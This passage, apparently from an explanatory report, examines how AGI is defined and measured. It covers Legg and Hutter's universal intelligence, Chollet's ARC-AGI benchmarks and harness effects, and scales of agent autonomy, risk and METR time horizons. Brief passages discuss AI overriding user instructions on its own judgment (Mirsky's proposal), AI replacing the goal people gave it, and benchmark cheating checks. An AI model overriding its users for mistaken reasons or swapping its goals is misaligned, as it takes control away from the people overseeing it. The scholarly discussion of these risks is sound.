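The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. A toy case with only two environments illustrates the effect of this choice. Agent A scores 1 in a maze and 0 in a card game, while agent B scores 0.5 in the maze and 1 in the card game. On one reference machine, the maze has a complexity of 2 bits and the card game 5 bits. Another machine, with a built-in instruction for shuffling cards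 but none for drawing walls, could reverse these two figures.

| | Maze 2 bits, card game 5 bits | Maze 5 bits, card game 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the maze | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ = 0.031 |
| Weight of the card game | 2⁻⁵ = 0.031 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |
| Agent A | 0.25 × 1 + 0.031 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.031 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.031 |
| Agent B | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.031 × 1 = 0.156 | 0.031 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.266 |

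A is more intelligent on one machine and B on the other, although both agents behave exactly as before.

The choice of universal machine can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Something's complexity on any two universal machines differs by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A few thousand bits hardly matter to the complexity of something a billion bits long, so the choice is harmless for many purposes. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 3 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of eight, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The choice can also cause the largest proportional changes in complexity for simple environments, which dominate the sum.

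In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how badly the choice of reference machine can affect the measure. A prior is a set of starting beliefs about which environments are likely, and the weights 2^(−K) can serve as one. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward under this prior and so gets the highest possible universal intelligence, provided that the examiner uses the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine on which some of the simplest environments cut off all reward forever if the agent departs from a given routine, which could be almost any routine that earns a little reward. An AIXI with this prior sticks to the routine and never discovers that departing from it wouldn't end the reward. It can score close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine.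 Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The objection does not depend on a machine as contrived as theirs. Noughts and crosses is simpler than running a hospital when complexity is measured in everyday programming languages, but a disagreement of only 3 bits was enough in the toy case, and nobody has found an accepted criterion for the most natural machine. The reference machine is therefore a hidden parameter in an otherwise exact definition.

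### The anytime test

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn universal intelligence into a test that an examiner could give. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a variant that also counts how long a program takes to run, which makes it computable. The examiner generates a sample of environments instead of summing over all of them, and balances the rewards so that random behaviour earns zero on average. The test starts with simple environments, then moves to more complex ones if the subject does well and simpler ones if it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time and get an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. As the AGI Society notes, this suits agents of very different levels and speeds. In principle, an examiner could give the same test to a chimpanzee, a child and a program that makes a thousand moves a second.

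In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error, and the two did about equally well. Nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so the test in that form lacked construct validity. People probably had no advantage because small, randomly generated environments contain little of the structure that people are good at exploiting, such as objects, causes and other people's intentions. The test also still has a reference machine, because its environments have to be written in some language.

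### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet started from how people learn and not from the set of all computable environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after about 45,000 years of simulated play. Chollet's definition gives credit for how little a system needs in order to acquire a skill. Without its weights and other refinements, the formula is roughly

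intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the information it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test departs from what the system has practised. Two systems might each start with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 90. The denominators, priors plus experience, are then 20 and 100, so the faster learner is five times as intelligent on that task.

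Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, so his full formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed. He also restricts the average to a stated scope of tasks and recommends a scope close to human life, because he regards human intelligence as specialised too.

Some definitions of intelligence leave out learning. Ng defines it as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them, and treats how efficiently a system acquired that ability as a separate matter. By this definition, a language model with frozen parameters could be intelligent in a domain where it reliably gives correct answers, even if it could learn nothing more. An employer with a stable set of tasks has reason to accept this definition, because only the results matter. But the frozen model's skill is poor evidence of how well it would do work that does not exist yet. Since "general"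 is supposed to cover tasks nobody has listed, Chollet's approach seems to fit the word better.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is Chollet's practical substitute for his formula. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape, another to continue a pattern until it reaches a wall. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, number, space and goals that people acquire in early childhood. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. Chollet tried to keep priors and experience small and similar for everyone, so that differences in skill would reflect differences in learning.

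According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, language models' scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At the end of that year, o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public training tasks. Chollet's formula counts such training as experience, which should lower the result, but the benchmark does not adjust scores for it.

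ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. Its annual competition requires programs to run offline on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. One model in the 2026 competition, trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model has, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. By Chollet's standard, this result is more interesting than its rank suggests because the model started with so little prior knowledge.

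In ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, a player has to find the kind of information that a grid puzzle provides from the start. At each step, an AI receives a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it uses on each level with the human baseline. A system earns 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

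This makes 100% a higher standard than it sounds. OpenAI estimates from the human testing records that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The best model scored 0.51% at the launch in March. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with the harness that keeps its reasoning, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. With the adapter, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people.

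The table combines Faisal's figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*. Newer models have done better still. In November 2026, *Results* also listed all three companies' newest models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and over 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
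| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are good evidence that current models can learn a new game quickly. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes inside the game, not its thinking between moves or what it absorbed in training. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that what models already knew still limited how well they could reason. Models have improved a great deal since, but a high score cannot show how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from training on more kinds of puzzle.

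### What the harness changes

The standard harness is deliberately plain so that every company's model plays under the same conditions. OpenAI investigated it in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on the games than expected from its other results. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes in the record. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

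The same change had a larger effect on Astra. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on "max". With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including "none". So Astra could work out the games in either harness, but in the standard one it repeatedly lost what it had worked out. More reasoning on each turn partly made up for this.

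Constantin (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly made the difference between Astra's two scores, but it did not produce 99.9% by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3%, although it played the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private ones. It makes more sense to attribute each score to a combination of model and harness. This includes the standard score, since a model cannot play without a harness and the standard one provides only a poor memory.

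The harness can even change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about 2 points with the adapters. Comparisons of how well the two models learn therefore need to specify the test conditions.

Still, some harnesses contribute so much to the result that crediting the model with it would be misleading. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3%, with no change to the model. When it scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran that game with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, but that can account for only a small part of the rise. Schema supplies a method of inquiry,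 which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to test.

Under Chollet's definition, whatever people build into a harness is part of the system's priors, and a method designed for these games adds more priors than a general-purpose memory does. His ruling was similar. The Decoder reports that he accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. By this rule, Astra's 99.9% is a fair measure of the system that OpenAI sells. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, could therefore reasonably say that the model "saturates" the benchmark, though ARC Prize had wanted to see an AGI do it in the standard harness.

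Examining the whole system can also reveal learning that happens outside the model's parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model on a single graphics processor. The model's parameters do not change in response to the games, but as the agent plays, it writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that it consults later. Its play improves as the files fill up, so a tester who examined only the parameters would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned nothing.

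### Is generality always relative?

Majumdar, whose objection to "human-level" came up earlier, argues more broadly that a system can be general only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks together with how often each comes up. In his view, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't state a distribution.

His basic proof considers any agent that does one task well and another badly. The agent can meet the definition if the distribution contains only the task it does well, but fails if the distribution contains only the other task. The proof is valid but shows little, since nobody would call an agent general for succeeding in a world with a single task.

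A second result concerns small changes to the distribution of tasks. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks. If the system fails on none of the tasks in the original distribution but would fail on some task outside it, making that task slightly more than 5% of the total disqualifies the system. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes are enough, but his proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If a system already fails on 4% of tasks, adding enough tasks it fails to make up just over 1% of the total would disqualify it. The size of the change needed therefore depends on the margin between the system's failure rate and the permitted rate, which an examiner can measure.

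The more serious argument comes from learning theory. All learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every conceivable problem with equal weight, because most conceivable problems have no pattern to learn. A method can do better than others only by making assumptions that suit the problems it will meet. Legg and Hutter assumed that simple environments matter most, and Leike and Hutter showed that what counts as "simple" depends on a further choice. Chollet specified a scope of tasks and a set of priors. Majumdar is right that none of them found a form of generality that avoids such choices.

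He is less persuasive about how much this matters. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but police can issue speeding tickets because everyone on the road uses the ground as the frame. Some comparisons also have the same result under every distribution being considered. In the toy case, an agent that scored 1 in both the maze and the card game would beat A and B on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can have this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments, because some environment always rewards exactly the weaker agent's mistakes. Such an advantage is quite possible across the environments people care about. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 scores higher than GPT-5.6 on all three versions of ARC-AGI, so it ranks higher however the three are weighted.

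He also argues that no computable procedure could correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which no general method can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem also applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, and programmers routinely prove that about particular programs. The theorem rules out a certifier that works for every possible system, but researchers can still test one system on a sample of tasks and report the margin of error.

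The best evidence for Majumdar's worry comes from practical tests rather than mathematically contrived tasks. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same organisation designed all three to test the same kind of learning, yet the change of tasks took the model from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. The harness caused part of that fall, but even with better settings the model scored far below its earlier results. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which tests the invention of new ideas, in early 2027. Its first-day scores, before developers have had time to prepare, will be better evidence of generality than another 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

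## What autonomy means and how its levels are drawn

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but according to the comment in *Nature*, intelligence does not require autonomy. Neither position is clear without a definition of autonomy. People who call a system autonomous may mean that it acts without human intervention, that it chooses its own goals, that it governs itself by reasons, or that it maintains itself as organisms do. Some systems are autonomous in only one of these senses.

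### Four senses of autonomy

Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean the absence of human intervention. A common definition in robotics is the ability to operate "without a human operator for a protracted period of time". Feng, McDonald and Zhang adapt this to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). AI agents are programs that use AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or editing files. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement.

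The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law, and philosophers have often taken it to mean deciding one's own goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) adopts a three-level scale from 1990. At the lowest level, a system achieves objectives that people set. At the middle level, it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at the highest, it develops its own objectives. It also matters whether a system chooses its final goal or only the steps toward it. If a developer tells a program to fix a bug, the program may decide to write a test first, but the developer still set the final goal.

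Immanuel Kant tied autonomy to reason. He held that people act autonomously when they follow a moral principle that holds for everyone, not when they merely follow a desire. Adewumi and colleagues also describe a less demanding "procedural" version, in which people are autonomous if they act on desires they want to have. Smokers who wish they had no craving would fail this test when they light a cigarette, even if nobody interfered. Both versions seem hard to apply to a machine, because training can produce behaviour that fits a principle whether or not the machine understands it.

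Some biologists and philosophers reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that maintain themselves. A bacterium, for example, uses nutrients to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that let it take in more nutrients, and it dies if this process stops. The same idea underlies some accounts of embodiment.

The table applies the four senses to some hard cases.

| | Acts without intervention | Chooses its own goals | Governs itself by reasons | Maintains itself |
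|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for years | No | No | No, it only regulates the room |
| Script that copies files every night | Yes, until something breaks | No | No | No |
| Planetary rover | Yes, between messages from Earth | Only intermediate ones, such as a route | No | Slightly, by managing its power and temperature |
| Able AI agent that stops to ask | Only between questions | Only intermediate ones | Disputed | No |

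Defining autonomy only as the absence of human intervention would make a thermostat more autonomous than most AI agents, so some researchers also require a system to make decisions. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) rates autonomy from 0 to 5, with hard-coded tasks at 0. Her example is a factory arm that repeats the same motions even when the part it should assemble is missing. The nightly script works the same way. Yet Feng and colleagues say that an agent whose only tool is a calculator may have high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background without supervision. By that reasoning, the script would also be highly autonomous.

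A Mars rover has to act alone because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach it from Earth. Its operators send a plan, and the rover works out how to get around the rocks. This fits a definition of autonomy that Adewumi and colleagues attribute to NASA, the ability to function independently to achieve goals. But scientists on Earth still decide what the rover should study. Much of its independence also comes from distance. If a nearby engineer corrected its course every few seconds, the rover would have the same abilities but much less autonomy in the engineering sense.

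An agent that stops to ask for help is the most difficult case, because asking counts against it on one definition and can count in its favour on another. In the engineering sense, asking makes it less autonomous, since every answer it receives is a human intervention. On Mirsky's scale, however, an agent must decide for itself when to hand control to a person in order to rise from level 2 to level 3. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agents that could send email, run commands and manage files at only level 2, because they could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. If they learned to ask at the right moments, they would rise on Mirsky's scale but need more human involvement. The number of interruptions matters to an employer who wants to save on supervision, but the ability to judge when to defer matters more to one who worries about unsupervised mistakes.

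### Automation, agency and capability

Automation means that a machine does something a person would otherwise do. Some writers treat autonomy as the highest degree of automation, especially in driving. Others see a difference in kind, because an automated system does what its designers specified, whereas an autonomous one makes its own decisions and learns from its environment. The human-factors researcher David Kaber takes the second view and, according to *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), requires viability, independence and self-governance. Roughly, a system must be able to keep functioning in its surroundings, do so without outside help, and direct its own conduct. A thermostat would not meet these conditions, no matter how many rules its makers added.

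Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Feng and colleagues use "intention" loosely enough to cover machines, and in practice an agent's agency depends largely on its tools. Their calculator agent has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether a person must approve an action as a matter of autonomy, and whether anyone can undo it as a matter of agency. For example, deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible even if a manager approved it.

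Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use the term differently in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They treat autonomy as one of four components of agency, along with efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality. They place the ability to generate new goals under goal complexity, so a system could reach the top of their autonomy scale without ever choosing a goal of its own.

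Capability is how well a system performs. A very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must ask permission before every step. The two are easy to confuse because an unreliable system usually needs more help.

### What the level schemes measure

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces schemes that divide automation into levels to a ten-level scale Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scheme today is the six levels of driving automation published by SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. SAE advises against calling automated cars "autonomous", partly because they do not govern themselves.

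The driving levels depend on who must take over, and when. At level 2 the driver must stay engaged throughout. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At level 4 the car needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. A shuttle that runs without a driver on one campus road is therefore at level 4. A car that drives itself on every motorway in Europe but occasionally needs its driver to take over is at level 3.

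Several schemes for AI in general follow this model, but they measure different things, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the range of tasks that a system performs without oversight. Morris and colleagues grade the role of the AI in the autonomy scale that accompanies their Levels of AGI, and Feng and colleagues grade the role of the user.

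| Level | Driving automation | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Levels of AGI | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person does all the driving | Acts only as a person dictates | No AI | None |
| 1 | One function assists the driver | One automated task | Tool for minor sub-tasks | User is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent |
| 2 | Several functions combined, driver stays engaged | A range of tasks, person ready to take over at any time | Consultant with a substantive role, but only when invoked | User is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work |
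| 3 | Drives under certain conditions, driver ready to take over | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Collaborator on equal terms | User is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Needs no driver under certain conditions | All tasks under certain circumstances | Expert that leads, with human guidance | User is an approver, who resolves problems and signs off risky actions |
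| 5 | Needs no driver anywhere | All tasks, no oversight | Fully autonomous agent | User is an observer, with only an off-switch |

The shared numbers and names are misleading. "Consultant" describes the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale but the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues'. At level 5, the top of both scales, Morris and colleagues expect the agent to know when to consult people, whereas Feng and colleagues give the user no means of involvement except switching it off.

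A scale based on the range of tasks also has to specify which tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at level 3 because it chooses and plays its moves without supervision. They place the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, at the same level, though it works across many domains. The two can share a level only if "the majority of tasks" means the majority of the tasks each system is meant to do. They place Waymo's driverless cars at level 4 because the cars need even less human control within their own domain.

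The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a simpler scheme with four levels, which Lassiter and Bent also describe. From lowest to highest, a system only makes recommendations, acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person steps in, or acts without any human involvement. The middle two levels differ in what happens if the supervisor does nothing, which is easy to check. But the scheme does not account for task difficulty, so a thermostat could reach the highest level.

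### One coding agent on each scale

Cognition introduced Devin, a software-engineering agent, in 2024. A developer gives it a task, and it plans the work, writes and runs code on its own virtual computer, and submits the changes for review. In 2025 Feng and colleagues placed it at level 4. The other placements in the table come from applying each scale's wording to this same way of working. The last scale, from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), grades how much of a program's flow the model controls.

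| Scale | Devin's place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | It involves the user when it is stuck or needs approval |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Level 3 of 5 | It does most of the work but leaves critical decisions to people |
| Levels of AGI | Level 2 or 4 of 5 | It starts only when invoked, but then leads the work |
| Driving automation, by analogy | Level 3 of 5 | A developer must be ready to take over |
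| Mirsky | Level 2 or 3 of 5 | It depends on how reliably Devin recognises that it needs help |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Highest of five | It writes and runs new code |

Devin could plausibly fit two levels on the Levels of AGI scale because the wording combines who starts the work with who leads it. Morris and colleagues give a programmer using a code-generating model as an example of level 2, but they had in mind the models of 2023, which mostly supplied code for a person to use. The last row, Mitchell and colleagues' scale, differs most from the others because even an agent that asks its user a question every minute could be at the top if it writes and runs its own code.

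The same level number can mean different things on different scales. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) treated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2. They also found that one product could span several levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4. Agents that companies build with HubSpot's Breeze are at levels 1 to 3 while somebody configures them, but reach level 5 when events such as a database change trigger them automatically. Some command-line coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit a file or run a command. A user who turns these confirmations off makes the agent more autonomous without changing the model, so a rating needs to include the settings.

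### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses autonomy to help decide which systems it covers. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which may adapt after deployment and which infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A recital explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. This is autonomy in the engineering sense, and the threshold is very low because the definition requires some independence but no particular level of it.

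The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 clarify the threshold by excluding systems designed to work only with full manual involvement. A system can qualify even if a person has to supply every input, as long as it produces the output itself and nobody controls or exactly specifies that output. A chatbot that only responds to prompts therefore has enough autonomy for the Act, though it would be at or near the bottom of most of the scales above. The guidelines also recognise that human involvement can be indirect, for example through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise the work.

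They connect autonomy closely with inference, which helps classify the thermostat and the nightly script. Both run without human intervention, but the Act's definition is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, because such systems do not infer anything.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Their main example varies only the user's role and keeps the model, its tools, its environment and the user's request the same. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises pages. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and does part of the work. A consultant can comment on the agent's work but cannot take over. An approver might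 supply a password or confirm the report's format. An observer receives the finished report without being asked anything.

Companies already make such decisions. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at ExxonMobil, rate what a system can do and what it is allowed to do on two five-level scales. Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permitted autonomy. They then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

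One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue a goal through several steps, which puts it at level 4 for capability. The company permits only level 3, with a person supervising, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at level 3 for capability but may only give advice, which is level 2, because nobody could undo the mistake if an engineer installed the wrong equipment in a well on its recommendation.

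These examples show that developers can give a capable system little autonomy. It is less clear whether they can give an incapable system a lot. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit, and Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. Feng and colleagues reply that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Both sides are partly right, because capability limits what an agent can achieve alone but not how long people can leave it running. A developer can remove the approval step from an unreliable agent, which will then operate without intervention and often fail.

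Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a user provides the kind of help that belongs to level 4, then level 3 and so on, until the agent reaches the threshold. Feng and colleagues want this test to measure autonomy separately from capability, but the result depends on both. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 90% with user approvals is at level 5 if the threshold is 70% but at level 4 if it is 90%, though its design is the same. An agent designed to operate without a user would not reach level 5 if it nearly always failed.

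Many other evaluations infer autonomy from capability more directly, for instance from the length of task that a model can complete alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have treated the ability to carry out certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a warning sign in their safety frameworks. Feng and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how much help an agent would have needed. If one agent can earn money alone and another needs only a single click of approval, the two pose similar risks. That is a good reason to record near misses. It is also a reason to keep testing capability, because one user can easily grant a permission that another withholds. A safety team that wants to know what a model could do for any user should therefore test it with the restrictions removed, while a company deciding whether to let an agent change its database also needs to know about the restrictions.

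### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that giving an AI agent more control increases the risk to people, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their scale has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

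Mitchell and colleagues consider 14 values in turn. For nine of them, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, they conclude that risk grows with autonomy. Models make mistakes, and when an agent takes many steps, one mistake can lead to others. Developers who control which code an agent may run can also block dangerous actions, but an agent that writes its own code could cause a breach they did not foresee. For the other five values, such as efficiency, greater autonomy can help or harm. Giving an agent more of the work saves time if the agent is accurate, but otherwise people have to sort out its errors. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning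 systems.

The argument is strongest when "fully autonomous" means able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", as Mitchell and colleagues define it in their text. Their table of levels omits that qualification, so a coding agent that works in a sealed environment and needs approval for every command would also count as fully autonomous. Such an agent can do far less damage than one with access to a company's live systems, and people keep much more control over it.

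If autonomy means acting without human intervention, more autonomy does not always bring more risk. A thermostat acts without intervention but is nearly harmless because it can do so little, so risk also depends on what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. Risk depends on the quality of the intervention too. Feng and colleagues note that users may introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to follow, in which case leaving the agent alone could be safer.

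Adewumi and colleagues also oppose fully autonomous AI, but they define it as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They worry mainly that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one harmful to humanity. A ban based on their definition would allow a coding agent that only carries out its user's requests, while a ban based on Mitchell and colleagues' table would prohibit it. Adewumi and colleagues also consider autonomous weapons without responsible oversight an existential threat, even if the weapons merely adapt to their environment.

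Autonomy in the sense of governing oneself by reasons could even make a system safer. Mirsky gives the example of a guide dog, which learns to refuse an order to walk forward when a car is coming. She wants AI systems to be able to override instructions that would cause harm. This protects people only if the system judges the danger correctly, and a system that overrides its user for bad reasons would be more dangerous than an obedient one.

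## How autonomy has been measured

Under a level scheme, an assessor decides which description fits an agent. Researchers have also tried to quantify autonomy by recording the length of the tasks an AI can complete alone, how long people leave an agent to work, and what an agent's code lets it do without permission. All three measures relate to autonomy in the engineering sense, the absence of human intervention. Artificial life researchers have instead quantified how far a system's behaviour follows from its own past.

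### The time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it, and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, the time a person might need to look up a fact.

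METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier problems.

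According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR times are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

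The AI then attempts each task about six times with nobody helping it, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- α reflects the model's overall ability.
- β is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

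At the 50% horizon the odds of success are even, so the left-hand side is ln(1) = 0. At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, so it is ln(4), or about 1.39. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6. Going from even odds to four to one takes 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings of the task length, which divides it by 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour. The same curve gives the model a 35% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a task of about 25 hours.

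These figures are realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays from METR's report that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two horizons imply a slope of about 0.56.

Because the curve has only two parameters, a change at one end also moves the other. If the model in the example improved only on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve might have a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a flatter slope of 0.5. Its 80% horizon would then drop from about 60 minutes to 53, although the model had got no worse at anything. METR acknowledges this problem in a note on the limits of the measure, and adds that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Almost all of those tasks would have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

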